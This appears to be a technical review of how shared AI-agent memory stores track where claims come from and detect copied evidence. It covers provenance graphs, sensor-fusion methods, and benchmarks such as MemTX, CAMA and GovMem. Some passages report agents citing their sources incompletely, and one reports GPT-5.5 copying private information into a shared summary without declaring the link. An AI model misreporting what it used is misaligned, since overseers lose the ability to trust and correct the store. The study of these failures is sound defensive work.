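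Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give an example from an existing set of conversations. A woman hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. The resulting memory records that she is building the academy and that her network supports the effort. A perfect record of the memory's lineage would lead back to the right conversation, but that conversation doesn't establish either claim.

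### Independence as separate roots

He and Yu use the graph to define when two claims are independent. Roots(m) is the set of roots behind entry m that the store's policy recognises as sources. Entries u and v are independent if and only if:

Roots(u) ≠ ∅, Roots(v) ≠ ∅, and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

Two entries are independent if each has at least one recognised source and they have none in common. Entries m1, m2 and m3 all have the root set {L}, so no two of them are independent. Entry m4 has the root set {T}, so it is independent of the other three, but it can't corroborate them because it contradicts them. A policy that required two independent sources for a claim would accept neither 30 nor 60 seconds until someone ran another test.

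The requirement for a recognised source matters when B fails to record that m2 came from m1. Without that arrow, m2 is itself a root. If m2 counted as a recognised source, its root set would be {m2}, which is disjoint from {L}, so the copy would count as independent evidence. Under a stricter policy, an agent's unsourced note would not be a recognised source, so m2 would have an empty root set and would not count as independent of any other entry.

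This protection fails if B records only some of what it used. Suppose B takes the timeout from m1, glances at a configuration file K that doesn't mention timeouts, and cites only K. Its root set is then {K}, which is neither empty nor shared with m1.

### Too strict for some claims, too lenient for others

Suppose another agent reads log L, runs a new test U that also gives 30 seconds, and writes m6 from both. The root set of m6 is {L, U}. Since m6 shares L with m1, the two entries are not independent under the rule. But if U is as reliable as the other investigations, it should triple the odds on 30 seconds, and a reader that ignored m6 would lose that evidence.

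Pooling the roots avoids this loss. The entries for 30 seconds have two distinct roots between them, L and U, so the reader counts two sources. Similarly, in tests by He and Yu, a claim that needs corroboration must have two independent roots.

Pooling can also mislead, because two roots may provide only one piece of evidence. If the agent used U only to check that the clock in log L was accurate, U by itself is not evidence about the timeout. The set would still be {L, U} if U supported the timeout independently, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

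The rule can mistake related entries for independent ones when the graph omits a shared origin. Suppose the company that runs the service issues a press release giving the timeout as 30 seconds, and two websites copy it. One agent reads the first page, P1, and another reads the second, P2. If the press release isn't in the store, the agents' entries have the root sets {P1} and {P2}, so the rule counts them as independent. If someone adds the release and links it to both pages, both root sets become {release}, and the rule no longer counts the entries as independent.

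He and Yu call their definition conservative because several web pages that lead back to one document share its root. The pages share that root only if the document is in the graph. Even a complete graph can't reveal every shared error. For example, two agents on the same model might make the same mistake when reading two different logs. Entries that pass the rule have no recorded source in common, but their errors may not be independent.

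### Twenty-four cases written by hand

He and Yu tested their system on 24 cases that they wrote themselves. In 19, an agent was about to make a statement that it should have withheld or qualified. In the other five, the statement was properly supported.

| Release rule | Unsafe statements released unqualified | Supported statements released |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
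| Check the source label on each entry | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| He and Yu's system | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

Their system blocked 17 of the unsafe statements and, in two cases with conflicting claims, reported the conflict instead.

Only three of the 19 unsafe cases are about repeated sources. One is a chain of three derivations from a single root, and another involves partly overlapping roots. The other 16 cover other problems, such as expired permissions, private records and outdated preferences. The program also received a list of the roots for each claim, so it never had to trace them through a graph.

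The tests didn't use a language model, so the perfect score shows that the program applied the rules as He and Yu intended. It doesn't show that agents would record the right roots, or that readers would reach more accurate conclusions with this system. He and Yu describe an experiment with working agents that could test this, but have not reported running it.

### Asking writers what they used

The graph is only as accurate as its arrows. One way to get the arrows is to ask each writer to list what it used, which is called declared lineage. This keeps the lists short, but writers leave things out.

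Liu and Zhao examined 400 memories that two writing systems had produced from two sets of long conversations. The passages the system cited were not enough to support the memory in 42.5 per cent of cases from one set and 51.0 per cent from the other. Liu and Zhao then used a keyword search to find up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation. With these added, about 60 per cent of the memories that had lacked enough support now had it.

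Between a quarter and a third of all the memories therefore had support that the writer hadn't fully cited. Language models assigned most of these labels, though human reviewers agreed with 96 per cent of the sample they checked. The memories came from conversations rather than from agents using a shared store, who may cite their support even less fully.

If a writer leaves out a passage from the original conversation, a well-supported claim may look unsupported. Omitting an earlier entry may make a copy look like a new finding. Liu and Zhao avoided this in their own checks by not treating earlier memories as independent evidence for claims drawn from the same conversation.

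### Logging everything that writers read

The alternative is logged lineage, in which software links each new entry to everything in the writer's context. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) does this for everything an agent writes, including the claims it saves. An entry therefore inherits the sources of every note its writer read, including notes the writer didn't use.

Suppose eight agents each run their own test of the service and record the result. The first four work at the same time and read no entries. Each of the other four reads two entries to learn how to set up the test, but doesn't use their results.

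| Entry | Entries its writer read | Logged roots | Earlier entries it is independent of under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | none | T1 | – |
| e2 | none | T2 | 1 of 1 |
| e3 | none | T3 | 2 of 2 |
| e4 | none | T4 | 3 of 3 |
| e5 | e1, e2 | T1, T2, T5 | 2 of 4 |
| e6 | e3, e4 | T3, T4, T6 | 3 of 5 |
| e7 | e5, e6 | T1 to T7 | 0 of 6 |
| e8 | e2, e7 | T1 to T8 | 0 of 7 |

There were eight separate tests, but under the rule at most four entries are all independent of one another. Any later entry whose writer reads e7 or e8 will share a root with every entry in the table. Lists of roots can also grow quickly. If each agent runs one test and reads three entries with no roots in common, entries in successive generations have 1, 4, 13 and 40 roots each.

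Pooling the roots would give the right answer here, since the eight entries have eight distinct roots, but it can go badly wrong when entries disagree. In the earlier example, the fifth agent, E, read m1 to m4 and wrote m5, "Timeout confirmed at 30 seconds after review." With logged lineage, m5 has the roots L and T. Pooling then gives 30 seconds two sources, L and T, and 60 seconds only one, T, so T counts in favour of 30 seconds even though it is the test that contradicts that claim. Evidence edges like those in *PGMem* could prevent this, but something has to judge which sources support which claims.

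Security researchers face a similar problem when they label sensitive data and track the labels through an agent's work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. Under that assumption, every piece of data eventually carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

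*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) simulated how such labels spread through teams of agents. An agent that encountered a sensitive label kept it for the rest of the task. Labels spread less when more agents shared the work or when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools, but no arrangement stopped the spread. The simulation used no language models and tracked sensitivity rather than evidence, but it suggests that an agent that handles one question and reads few notes would leave a more useful log than one that works on everything.

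*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a middle way developed by Siddiqui and colleagues. Software identifies which inputs influenced a response, then has the model regenerate the response from those inputs alone. If B's context held m1 and 20 irrelevant entries, B would rewrite m2 from m1 alone, and the log would list only m1. This requires extra runs of the model, and the result depends on the software finding the right inputs.

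A store could also record both declared and logged roots. If two entries share a declared root, they almost certainly have a common source. If they share no logged root, they have no common source that the system knows about. Pairs that share only a logged root are uncertain, and a reader could check these first.

### Keeping the alternatives

Researchers who built earlier reasoning programs needed a way to tell which beliefs to give up when an assumption failed. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system (1986) stores each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to establish it. In a shared agent memory, the relevant assumption is that a given source is right.

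Suppose a second test, V, also gives a timeout of 60 seconds, and a measurement, S, shows that a certain upload takes 45 seconds.

| Claim | Sets of sources that are enough to establish it |
|---|---|
| The timeout is 30 seconds (m1, m2 and m3) | {L} |
| The timeout is 60 seconds | {T} or {V} |
| The upload will finish before the timeout | {T, S} or {V, S} |

The claim about the upload needs S and at least one of the two tests, T and V. If T turns out to be faulty, V and S still support the claim, but if S is wrong, the claim has no support left. A plain list of its roots, {T, V, S}, would not show that S is required while either test is enough to go with it.

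The same notation distinguishes the two versions of m6. If the log (L) and the new test (U) each support 30 seconds on their own, the sets are {L} and {U}. If the agent used U only to check the log's clock, the only set is {L, U}. Copying adds no new set, because combining {L} from m1 with {L} from m2 in m3 gives {L} again.

De Kleer's system also records combinations of assumptions that can't all be true. The service has only one timeout, so T and A's reading of L can't both be right. A verdict of 30 seconds recorded as depending on both would have no consistent support.

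He and Yu use a similar rule for withdrawn sources. A claim keeps its support if at least one complete set of dependencies satisfies the policy and contains no withdrawn source. In one of their test cases, a claim with three roots still passes after losing one because the other two are enough.

The number of these sets can grow very quickly, because n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible combinations. The reasoning program also has to report every derivation, which agents don't do reliably. And the sets show which sources are enough to support a conclusion, but not how much each source should change a reader's confidence.

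### Subtracting what both sides already know

Belief propagation, a method for combining evidence across a network, accounts for the strength of evidence as well as its origin. Each node sends its neighbours messages summarising its evidence. The University of Washington's *Gaussian graphical models* gives the formula for these messages, which multiplies together the messages a node has received from all its neighbours except the recipient.

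In belief propagation, B's message to A leaves out what A sent to B. Suppose A and B have separate evidence for a claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. A sends its 3 to B, which multiplies it by its own 3 to get 9. B then returns only its own 3, so A also gets 9. If B returned 9 instead, A would multiply it by 3 and get 27, counting its own evidence twice.

Omitting the receiver's own message works exactly when there is only one path between any two nodes. If A writes to B, B to C and C to A, A's evidence can return to A through C, even though C leaves out anything A sent it directly. A shared store creates many such loops because agents can read each other's entries, including entries based on their own.

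Engineers who combine readings from networks of sensors use a channel filter for the same purpose. For each link, the filter keeps a running estimate of the information that the two ends already share, and subtracts it when their estimates are combined. Engineers usually measure information as inverse variance (1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error), which adds up across independent estimates.

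If two estimates each have a variance of 4, each has an inverse variance of 0.25. Independent estimates would give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which cuts the variance to 2. But if one is a copy of the other, all the information is shared, and the calculation is:

0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25

The variance correctly stays at 4. If each sensor instead adds a new measurement worth 0.25 to a shared estimate worth 0.25, they have 0.5 each, and the combined value is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. This counts the shared estimate once and both new measurements in full. The rule of disjoint roots would only show that the two estimates are dependent. Teaching slides from UDRC, a British university research network, describe the same subtraction for a central node that receives its own earlier prediction back from the sensors.

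The method extends to probabilities. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) describes how to remove the distribution that two agents have in common before combining their beliefs. In the timeout example, after reading log L, A puts the odds that the timeout is 30 seconds at 3 to 4. Suppose B starts from m1, runs a test that also supports 30 seconds, and reaches 9 to 4. Both beliefs include the starting odds and the evidence from L, which together give 3 to 4. Multiplying A's odds by B's and dividing by 3/4 gives 9 to 4, which counts the starting odds, the log and B's test once each.

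To avoid counting the same information twice, agents need either a full record of where their information came from or a network without loops. *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) lists the conditions under which the channel filter gives every agent the best possible estimate. Data must not circle back to its sender, agents must exchange messages at every step without delay, and the models must be linear with normally distributed errors.

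A store of written notes doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions. A provenance graph can supply the pedigree and show which sources two entries share, but not how much information came from each source. When the amount of overlap is unknown, engineers use more cautious rules that don't require it.

### Repairing the store when a source fails

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that uses the graph mainly to correct mistakes. An agent first stages an entry as a draft and links it to the entries it came from. Other agents normally can't see the draft until the system has checked and committed it.

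The system makes four checks. The writer must have a confidence of at least 0.6, unless the source is highly trusted. The entry must be currently valid, it must not conflict with another entry in a way the system can't resolve, and it must not depend on anything that is being withdrawn. Before an agent takes an action that can't be undone, such as issuing a refund, the system also checks for unfinished drafts that could affect it.

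When an agent withdraws a committed entry, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes beliefs and sets summaries aside to be rebuilt from the remaining sources. It marks reversible actions for compensation and records irreversible ones as leaked.

In the timeout example, withdrawing m1 would therefore revoke m2 and set m3 aside. But the repair starts only if A discovers its mistake. MemTX also doesn't count independent roots, as He and Yu point out. It might even keep out m4, the entry that could expose the mistake. If D's test has the same authority as A's log reading, MemTX treats m4 as an unresolved conflict and holds it for human review.

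The repair can also remove too much, because MemTX revokes every belief derived from a withdrawn entry, even one that another source would still support. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) instead has a model look for other current evidence that fully supports the claim. The model is instructed to exclude anything that depends on the failed source, and not to treat repetition or the lack of a link as proof of independence.

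### What the MemTX tests found

The MemTX researchers wrote 90 test cases involving problems such as false tool results, late updates and conflicting entries. Sixty were traps, and 30 were legitimate tasks that an overcautious system might block. They also wrote 56 harder cases that combined several problems. The table compares MemTX with Cordon, an earlier system for managing agents' actions, which the researchers modified so it could revoke derived entries.

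| Model | MemTX, main cases | Cordon with revocation, main cases | MemTX, harder cases | Cordon with revocation, harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 39.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

MemTX had the highest success rate on the main cases with four of the five models, and was statistically tied with Cordon on GPT-5.5. In 24 further episodes, the researchers used each system's committed beliefs to decide on refunds. MemTX caused no wrong irreversible actions with any model, while the other systems caused them in 12.5 to 50 per cent of episodes.

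The graph accounted for part of the improvement. Removing the repair of derived entries reduced success on the main cases by about 11 percentage points. Removing the conflict check or the rule that derived entries inherit privacy restrictions had a similar effect. Sorting descendants by type during repair made no measurable difference to success, but it gave a better record of which actions needed correcting.

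The researchers also checked 5.5 million states of the program, using small stores of up to four records. The checks exposed a bug that left some derived entries unrepaired when a transaction was cancelled, but found no violations of the program's rules in the final version.

These results come from cases designed around the problems MemTX was built to handle, and the researchers reimplemented most of the rival systems themselves. The results show the value of repair and of controlling what enters the store. They don't show whether counting original sources helps, because the cases don't test whether a reader can recognise that several paraphrases come from one source.

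All nine systems, with every model, failed the group of harder cases in which an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX can block such a summary if the agent links it to the private entry, but GPT-5.5 copied the information without declaring the link. Repair would also fail if B wrote m2 without linking it to m1, because withdrawing m1 would leave m2 in the store.

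## How can shared origin be inferred when no record exists?

If B writes m2 without linking it to m1, the store has no record that the two entries share a source. Similar wording doesn't settle the question, since agents that ran separate tests could have written the same sentences. A reader therefore needs something beyond the entries themselves. It can assume the worst case for how they are related, compare what the same writers have claimed on other questions, or use a model that has learned from known copies which entries tend to share a source.

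### Assuming the worst

Engineers who combine estimates from sensor networks call this problem data incest, rumour propagation or double counting. *Distributed Multisensor Data Fusion under Unknown Correlation and Data Inconsistency* (Abu Bakr and Lee, 2017) describes two ways it can happen. Information may travel round a loop and return to its sender, or it may reach one node by several routes. In the timeout example, the first happens if A reads m2 and takes it for confirmation of m1, and the second happens when E reads both. Either way, the combined estimate appears more precise than it is.

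*State Estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case. Two nodes start with the same estimate from a single source and take turns sending their estimates to each other. The receiver always treats what arrives as independent. Suppose the initial estimate has a variance of 4, or an inverse variance of 0.25. The first exchange raises the receiver's inverse variance to 0.5, and the next three produce 0.75, 1.25 and 2. The claimed variance falls to 0.5 after four exchanges and about 0.03 after ten, although nobody has taken a new measurement.

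A channel filter would prevent this by subtracting what the two nodes share, but it has to know how much that is. Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, doesn't. If A and B have estimates x_A and x_B with variances P_A and P_B, the combined variance P and estimate x are:

1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

x = P × [ω x_A/P_A + (1 − ω) x_B/P_B]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the user normally chooses the value that makes P smallest. Naive fusion, which assumes independence, uses the same formula without the weights. For two estimates of variance 4 that come from one measurement, the two methods give:

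naive fusion: 1/P = 1/4 + 1/4, so P = 2

covariance intersection: 1/P = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4, so P = 4

The second answer is 4 whatever the value of ω.

*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that the method never understates the variance, however the errors are correlated, as long as the input variances aren't understated. The proof is short for a single quantity. The combined error is a weighted average of the two original errors, with weights ωP/P_A and (1 − ω)P/P_B. It varies most when the errors are perfectly correlated, and its standard deviation is then P × [ω/s_A + (1 − ω)/s_B], where s_A and s_B are the original standard deviations. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the square of the bracketed term is at most ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B, which is 1/P. The true variance is therefore at most P² × 1/P,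 or P.

Because A misread log L, a report from A of 30 seconds with a small variance would violate the condition on the inputs, and the guarantee would no longer hold. For a single quantity, the smallest P also comes from giving all the weight to the estimate with the smaller reported variance. In an example from Forsling and colleagues with variances of 1 and 4, the method returns the first estimate. A reader that applied this rule to self-reported confidence would believe the most confident entry in the store, which could easily be E's "confirmed at 30 seconds after review".

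Guarding against shared origin loses information when the sources are in fact independent. Averaging ten independent estimates, each with a variance of 4, would give a variance of 0.4. Covariance intersection leaves it at 4, which discards nine-tenths of the information. A similar rule for yes-or-no reports would give all the agreeing entries together the weight of one. In the earlier calculation, three independent reports of 30 seconds raised the probability of that value from 0.2 to 0.87. Under this rule it would rise only to 0.43, which is right if the reports are copies but far too low if they come from three separate tests.

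The guarantee doesn't extend to the rule for reports either. Suppose two agents each report 30 seconds with probability 0.75 if that value is true and 0.25 if it is false. If it is false, they always make the mistake together, so both report it with probability 0.25. If it is true, they never both fail to report it, so both report it with probability 0.5. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, less than the ratio of 3 for either report alone.

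Covariance intersection is more useful when the estimates are good at different things. Suppose A locates an object with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and B's variances are the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 1.8 in both directions, which is much better overall than either estimate. If the errors were independent, naive fusion would correctly give 0.9. Forsling and colleagues show the same factor of two for estimates at right angles like these. In a memory store, a rough equivalent is two entries that answer different parts of a question. A reader can use both without assuming that their writers worked separately.

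Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation, though not always for three or more. To get a tighter bound for two estimates, a reader has to learn something about how they are correlated.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends two practices that make this easier. First, nodes can exchange only what their latest measurement added instead of their full updated estimates. In a store, D would write "60 seconds in my own test" rather than its overall opinion after reading everyone's notes. Second, engineers can compare later errors with the uncertainty the system reported. Errors that are persistently too large suggest a missed correlation or another fault. In a store, this comparison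 has to wait until someone learns the true timeout.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents DEPEN, a method that looks for signs of copying in the claims themselves by comparing all the answers that two sources have given. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources often give the same true answer but rarely the same false one. Shared false answers are therefore much stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones.

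In one example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is always right, and sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, making some mistakes.

| Researcher | True employer (sources that gave it) | False answers (sources that gave them) |
|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT (1, 3 and 4) | Berkeley (2), MS (5) |
| Dewitt | MSR (1 and 2) | UWisc (3, 4 and 5) |
| Bernstein | MSR (all five) | none |
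| Carey | UCI (1) | AT&T (2), BEA (3, 4 and 5) |
| Halevy | Google (1 and 2) | UW (3, 4 and 5) |

A majority vote gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Sources 1 and 2 agree on three answers, all of them true, while sources 3 and 4 agree on five, three of which are false.

DEPEN turns this comparison into odds that two sources are dependent, meaning that they took some of their data from each other or from a common source:

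odds of dependence = prior odds × T^(shared true answers) × F^(shared false answers) × D^(disagreements)

Let ε be the chance that an independent answer is wrong, c the chance that a copier copied a given answer, and n the number of possible false answers to each question. Then:

T = (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε)

F = (cn + ε − cε)/ε

D = 1 − c

Dong and colleagues used ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100 on real data. With those values, each shared truth multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared mistake multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

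DEPEN then discounts the votes of suspected copiers. It counts the sources behind an answer one at a time and gives the first a full vote. For each later source, it multiplies the vote by 1 − cP for every source already counted, where P is the probability that the two are dependent. If c is 0.8 and P is always 0.4, three agreeing sources get votes of 1, 0.68 and 0.46, a total of 2.14. This is close to the 2.08 obtained by working through every possible pattern of copying.

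Detecting copying and identifying false answers each depend on the result of the other, so DEPEN alternates between them. In the first round, it treats each shared answer as possibly true or false and estimates the probability of dependence at 0.87 for sources 1 and 2 and at 0.99 for each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5. Discounting votes for likely dependence is enough to correct the answers for Dewitt and Halevy. Sources 1 and 2 now appear to share only true answers, so their probability of dependence falls to 0.18 in the second round, while the probabilities for the other three sources stay near 1.

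The discount has to apply from the start. If DEPEN began with an ordinary vote, the copied answers would win. The answers shared by sources 3, 4 and 5 would then all seem true, and the copying would be hard to detect.

Even so, DEPEN gets Carey wrong. The three sources that list BEA have 1.25 votes between them, while UCI and AT&T have one each. The copies keep a little weight because the method allows for a copier having found some of its answers independently. The timeout example has the same problem. Even if DEPEN assigned a 99 per cent probability to dependence between m1, m2 and m3, the three would together have 1.25 votes to m4's one, so the false majority would still win.

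An extended version, ACCU, also estimates how accurate each source is and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It finds Carey's employer in the fourth round, because by then source 1 has proved more reliable about the other researchers. But a method that weights sources by accuracy and ignores copying can be less accurate than a simple vote, because copies make each other look accurate. This happened in simulations where four-fifths of the sources were copiers.

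Dong and colleagues tested their methods on author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookstores, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote gave the right authors for 71 per cent of them, DEPEN for 83 per cent, and ACCU for 87 per cent.

### Why one claim is not enough

A reader that sees only m1 and m2 doesn't know whether the claim they share is true. With the settings above, two independent sources would agree on a claim 64 per cent of the time and two dependent ones 93 per cent of the time. If the prior probability of dependence is 0.2, as it was for the bookstores, one agreement raises that probability only to 0.27. If A and B had agreed on all of ten questions, the probability would be about 0.91. DEPEN needs a longer record like this, and in simulations its results were less accurate and less stable when sources answered fewer questions.

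Two writers may not have enough entries on the same subjects to compare. Of roughly 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 listed at least ten of the same books. Agents in a team may overlap even less, because they usually work on different parts of a job, and an agent that finds an answer in shared memory has little reason to write another. If each session counts as a new writer, there is almost nothing to compare.

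Someone also has to turn the notes into comparable answers, so that "half a minute" and "30 seconds" match. But memory stores usually date their entries, which rules out the earlier entry, m1, being a copy of the later one, m2. Dong and colleagues had only a snapshot of each bookstore's list, so they had to infer the direction of copying from differences in accuracy.

DEPEN's main clue, a shared mistake, is also weaker when the sources are language models. The figure of 400 assumes that two wrong sources will match only one time in a hundred. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. At that rate, the figure falls from 400 to about 7.

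With the original setting, DEPEN could easily mistake agents with a shared habit for copiers. This mistake may do little harm when DEPEN counts votes, since those agents don't provide independent support either. But if an operator responded by hiding the agents' notes from one another, the agents would keep making the same errors.

A mistake is harder to catch when the writer that made it is otherwise reliable. Dong and colleagues tested how many colluding sources it took to make ACCU accept a false answer against 25 other sources, only five of them independent. The colluders all gave the same false answer to one question. On the other questions, one colluder, the leader, answered by itself, and the rest copied it 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picked an answer at random. It took about 500 colluders when the leader was wrong on half of these other questions, but only four when it was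 always right on them.

The experiment involved deliberate falsification, but the second case resembles an honest error that a careful agent makes once and a few colleagues repeat. Because nearly everything these agents share is true, their agreement gives little sign of copying, and the first agent's good record makes its mistake more credible. Even with the accurate leader, it took more than 700 colluders to establish five false answers. The method is therefore better at catching sources that pass on many errors than at catching an isolated error like A's.

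### Learning which entries belong together

Lin and colleagues developed CAMA (Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration), a system that uses a neural network, trained on other questions, to predict which retrieved entries are based on the same evidence. It does not need a long history for each writer.

CAMA retrieves ten entries and has up to six evidence slots, each representing one underlying piece of evidence. The network takes the question and the entries together as input and divides each entry among the slots in shares that add up to 1. The groups depend on the question because two entries from one log may repeat each other on the timeout but provide separate evidence about something else. Recorded links between entries make the network more likely to group them but don't force it to.

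A slot's presence is the largest share that any entry has in it. Suppose one entry has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in two slots, and another has 0.7 and 0.3. The slots then have presences of 0.9 and 0.3. Adding a copy of the first entry doesn't change either presence, but it would increase both if presence were the sum of the shares.

To estimate how many independent sources it has, CAMA converts the presences into proportions, here 0.75 and 0.25, and calculates their Hill number, a measure of diversity. With the order of 2 that Lin and colleagues used, the formula is 1 divided by the sum of the squared proportions:

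effective number = 1/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6

Converting to proportions discards the absolute size of the presences. Suppose CAMA has a single entry that the network can't place at all, so the entry has a one-sixth share in each of the six slots. The proportions are equal, so the Hill number is 6, the same as for six entries that each fill their own slot. CAMA also calculates a confidence score for its assignments, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. It uses this score to choose what to do next, but its fixed test for having enough evidence uses only the Hill number and how sharply the probabilities favour one answer.

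To choose an answer, CAMA scores each entry's support for each candidate from −1 to 1 and averages the scores within each slot. It multiplies each average by the slot's presence and a reliability weight, then adds up the results. The reliability weight depends on whether the entries were direct observations, how accurate their writers have been, and what type of source they used.

If the network puts m1, m2 and m3 in one slot and m4 in another, and both slots are equally reliable, 30 and 60 seconds tie. If the assignment of m3 is uncertain and the network splits it evenly between the first slot and a third, the presences are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the Hill number is 2.8. Counting only support, 30 seconds then has 1.5 and 60 seconds has 1, so uncertainty about one copy gives the false majority back half a vote.

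Averaging also lets poor copies lower a good source's score. If an original entry scores 1 and two vague summaries of it score 0.4 each, the slot's average is 0.6. A false entry that scores 0.8 and has no copies would then rank higher.

CAMA can look for more evidence before it answers, in up to three steps. Expand rewrites the question and searches again, which might find m4 if the first search returned only m1, m2 and m3. Trace follows a recorded link from an entry to the one it came from, and may reveal that several entries have the same parent. Stop returns the most likely answer. Lin and colleagues trained the system to choose between these actions by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, with a small penalty for each search or trace. Without recorded links, CAMA can only use Expand and Stop.

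### What the CAMA tests measured

Lin and colleagues added paraphrased and summarised copies of existing entries to three benchmarks of long-term memory. They also added independent evidence, and recorded a link from each copy to its original. The table gives results on MemoryAgentBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model. MADAM-RAG, which has several agents retrieve and discuss conflicting evidence, was the strongest competing method.

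| System | Right answer found when copies of a wrong one outnumbered its independent support | Answers that changed when copies were added | Right answer found when the first search missed independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 33.5% | 44.8% | 4.9% |
| MADAM-RAG | 60.7% | 15.3% | 14.1% |
| CAMA | 71.2% | 7.8% | 36.2% |
| CAMA without slots | 48.2% | 32.7% | 28.9% |
| CAMA without links in the grouping | 63.4% | 13.8% | 34.2% |
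| CAMA without Trace | 64.8% | 15.2% | 27.1% |
| CAMA without Expand | 66.7% | 9.5% | 15.3% |

The slots made the largest difference to how CAMA handled copies. Removing them lowered the share of outnumbered right answers it found by 23 percentage points. Expand mattered most when the first search had missed something, but CAMA still got nearly two-thirds of those questions wrong. The pattern was similar on the other two benchmarks and with a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

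Lin and colleagues call the middle column replication sensitivity. It counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, and a system that ignored its memory would get a perfect score of zero. The first column is more informative, although voting did surprisingly well on it. A plain count of entries would fail on these questions unless the right answer also had copies or the search missed some copies of the wrong answer. The voting system may also have done more than count entries, since it made five calls to the language model per question.

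CAMA was the most accurate system, with an overall score of 67.3, compared with 51.3 for a system that simply retrieved entries and answered. It used about 14,600 tokens per question, compared with 3,200 for simple retrieval and 28,900 for MADAM-RAG. Lin and colleagues report that CAMA gained 1.10 points per thousand tokens and that HippoRAG, a graph-based system that used fewer tokens, gained 1.08. But they divide by all the tokens, including the 3,200 that simple retrieval also needs. Per thousand extra tokens, CAMA gained 1.4 points, fewer than HippoRAG's 2.4.

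The tests don't show how well CAMA works when there are no records. It uses recorded links in the grouping and in Trace, and Lin and colleagues also used them to train the network to recognize which entries belong together. They removed the links from the grouping in one version and removed Trace in another, but every version still used links somewhere. Their links were also complete because they made the copies themselves, whereas agents may leave out the links that matter most.

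The copies were easier to recognise than many real ones are likely to be, because paraphrases and summaries written to preserve an entry's meaning still resemble it. B's advice to "set the client to give up after 25 seconds" also depends on m1 but gives a different number, and a percentage calculated from a wrong figure may resemble the original even less.

The independent entries were also unusual, because Lin and colleagues chose ones whose evidence differed from that in the existing entries. A network could therefore do well on these tests by treating entries with the same content as copies and entries with different content as independent. That rule would fail if three agents each ran a test, got 30 seconds and recorded it in similar words. CAMA might merge their three results into one, and the benchmarks don't show how often it would.

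## Do independence rules keep false claims out of shared memory?

CAMA discounts copies when an agent reads the store. An admission policy is meant to stop them earlier, by deciding whether a proposed claim enters the store. In the timeout example, a policy that detected that m2 and m3 were copies could reject them, and one that required a second source could reject m1 too. Such a policy may admit false claims, or reject true ones and leave the agents without facts they need.

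Two studies from 2026 measured both failures, but they calculate their headline rates differently. Qi and colleagues report the share of admitted claims that should have been rejected, while Li and colleagues report the share of false claims that were admitted. A policy that admits ten claims, including the only false one proposed, would score 10 per cent on the first measure and 100 per cent on the second.

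### GovMem: group the support, then ask a person

Qi and colleagues' GovMem policy first gathers similar observations into one candidate claim and records where each came from. It then groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or a parent event, so that a group doesn't count as several votes. Next it looks for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies. Finally it admits the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

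The researchers began with generated claims. Some were true and had independent support, and others were true but copied. The rest were traps, such as false copies, outdated facts and claims applied too widely.

| Policy | Admitted claims that were unsafe | Safe claims admitted | Claims sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every observation | 59.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Count unique sources | 62.5% | 50% | 0% |
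| Check sources and scope | 50.0% | 50% | 0% |
| GovMem-lite | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| GovMem with verification | 4.0% | 96% | 15.1% |

Counting unique sources did worse than counting everything. Judging by the rates, it admitted 44 per cent fewer unsafe claims but also 50 per cent fewer safe ones, so a slightly larger share of what it admitted was unsafe. It probably rejected the true claims that had been copied, while still admitting traps whose sources looked distinct. GovMem-lite admitted no traps but also rejected half the safe claims, nearly all of which the fuller version recovered. This suggests that verification did more than grouping to save the true claims. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is built around the signals GovMem looks for, so GovMem was very likely to do well on it.

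The second test used the 120 human-labelled candidate memories from the researchers' own project. Of these, 67 were safe to store without review. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

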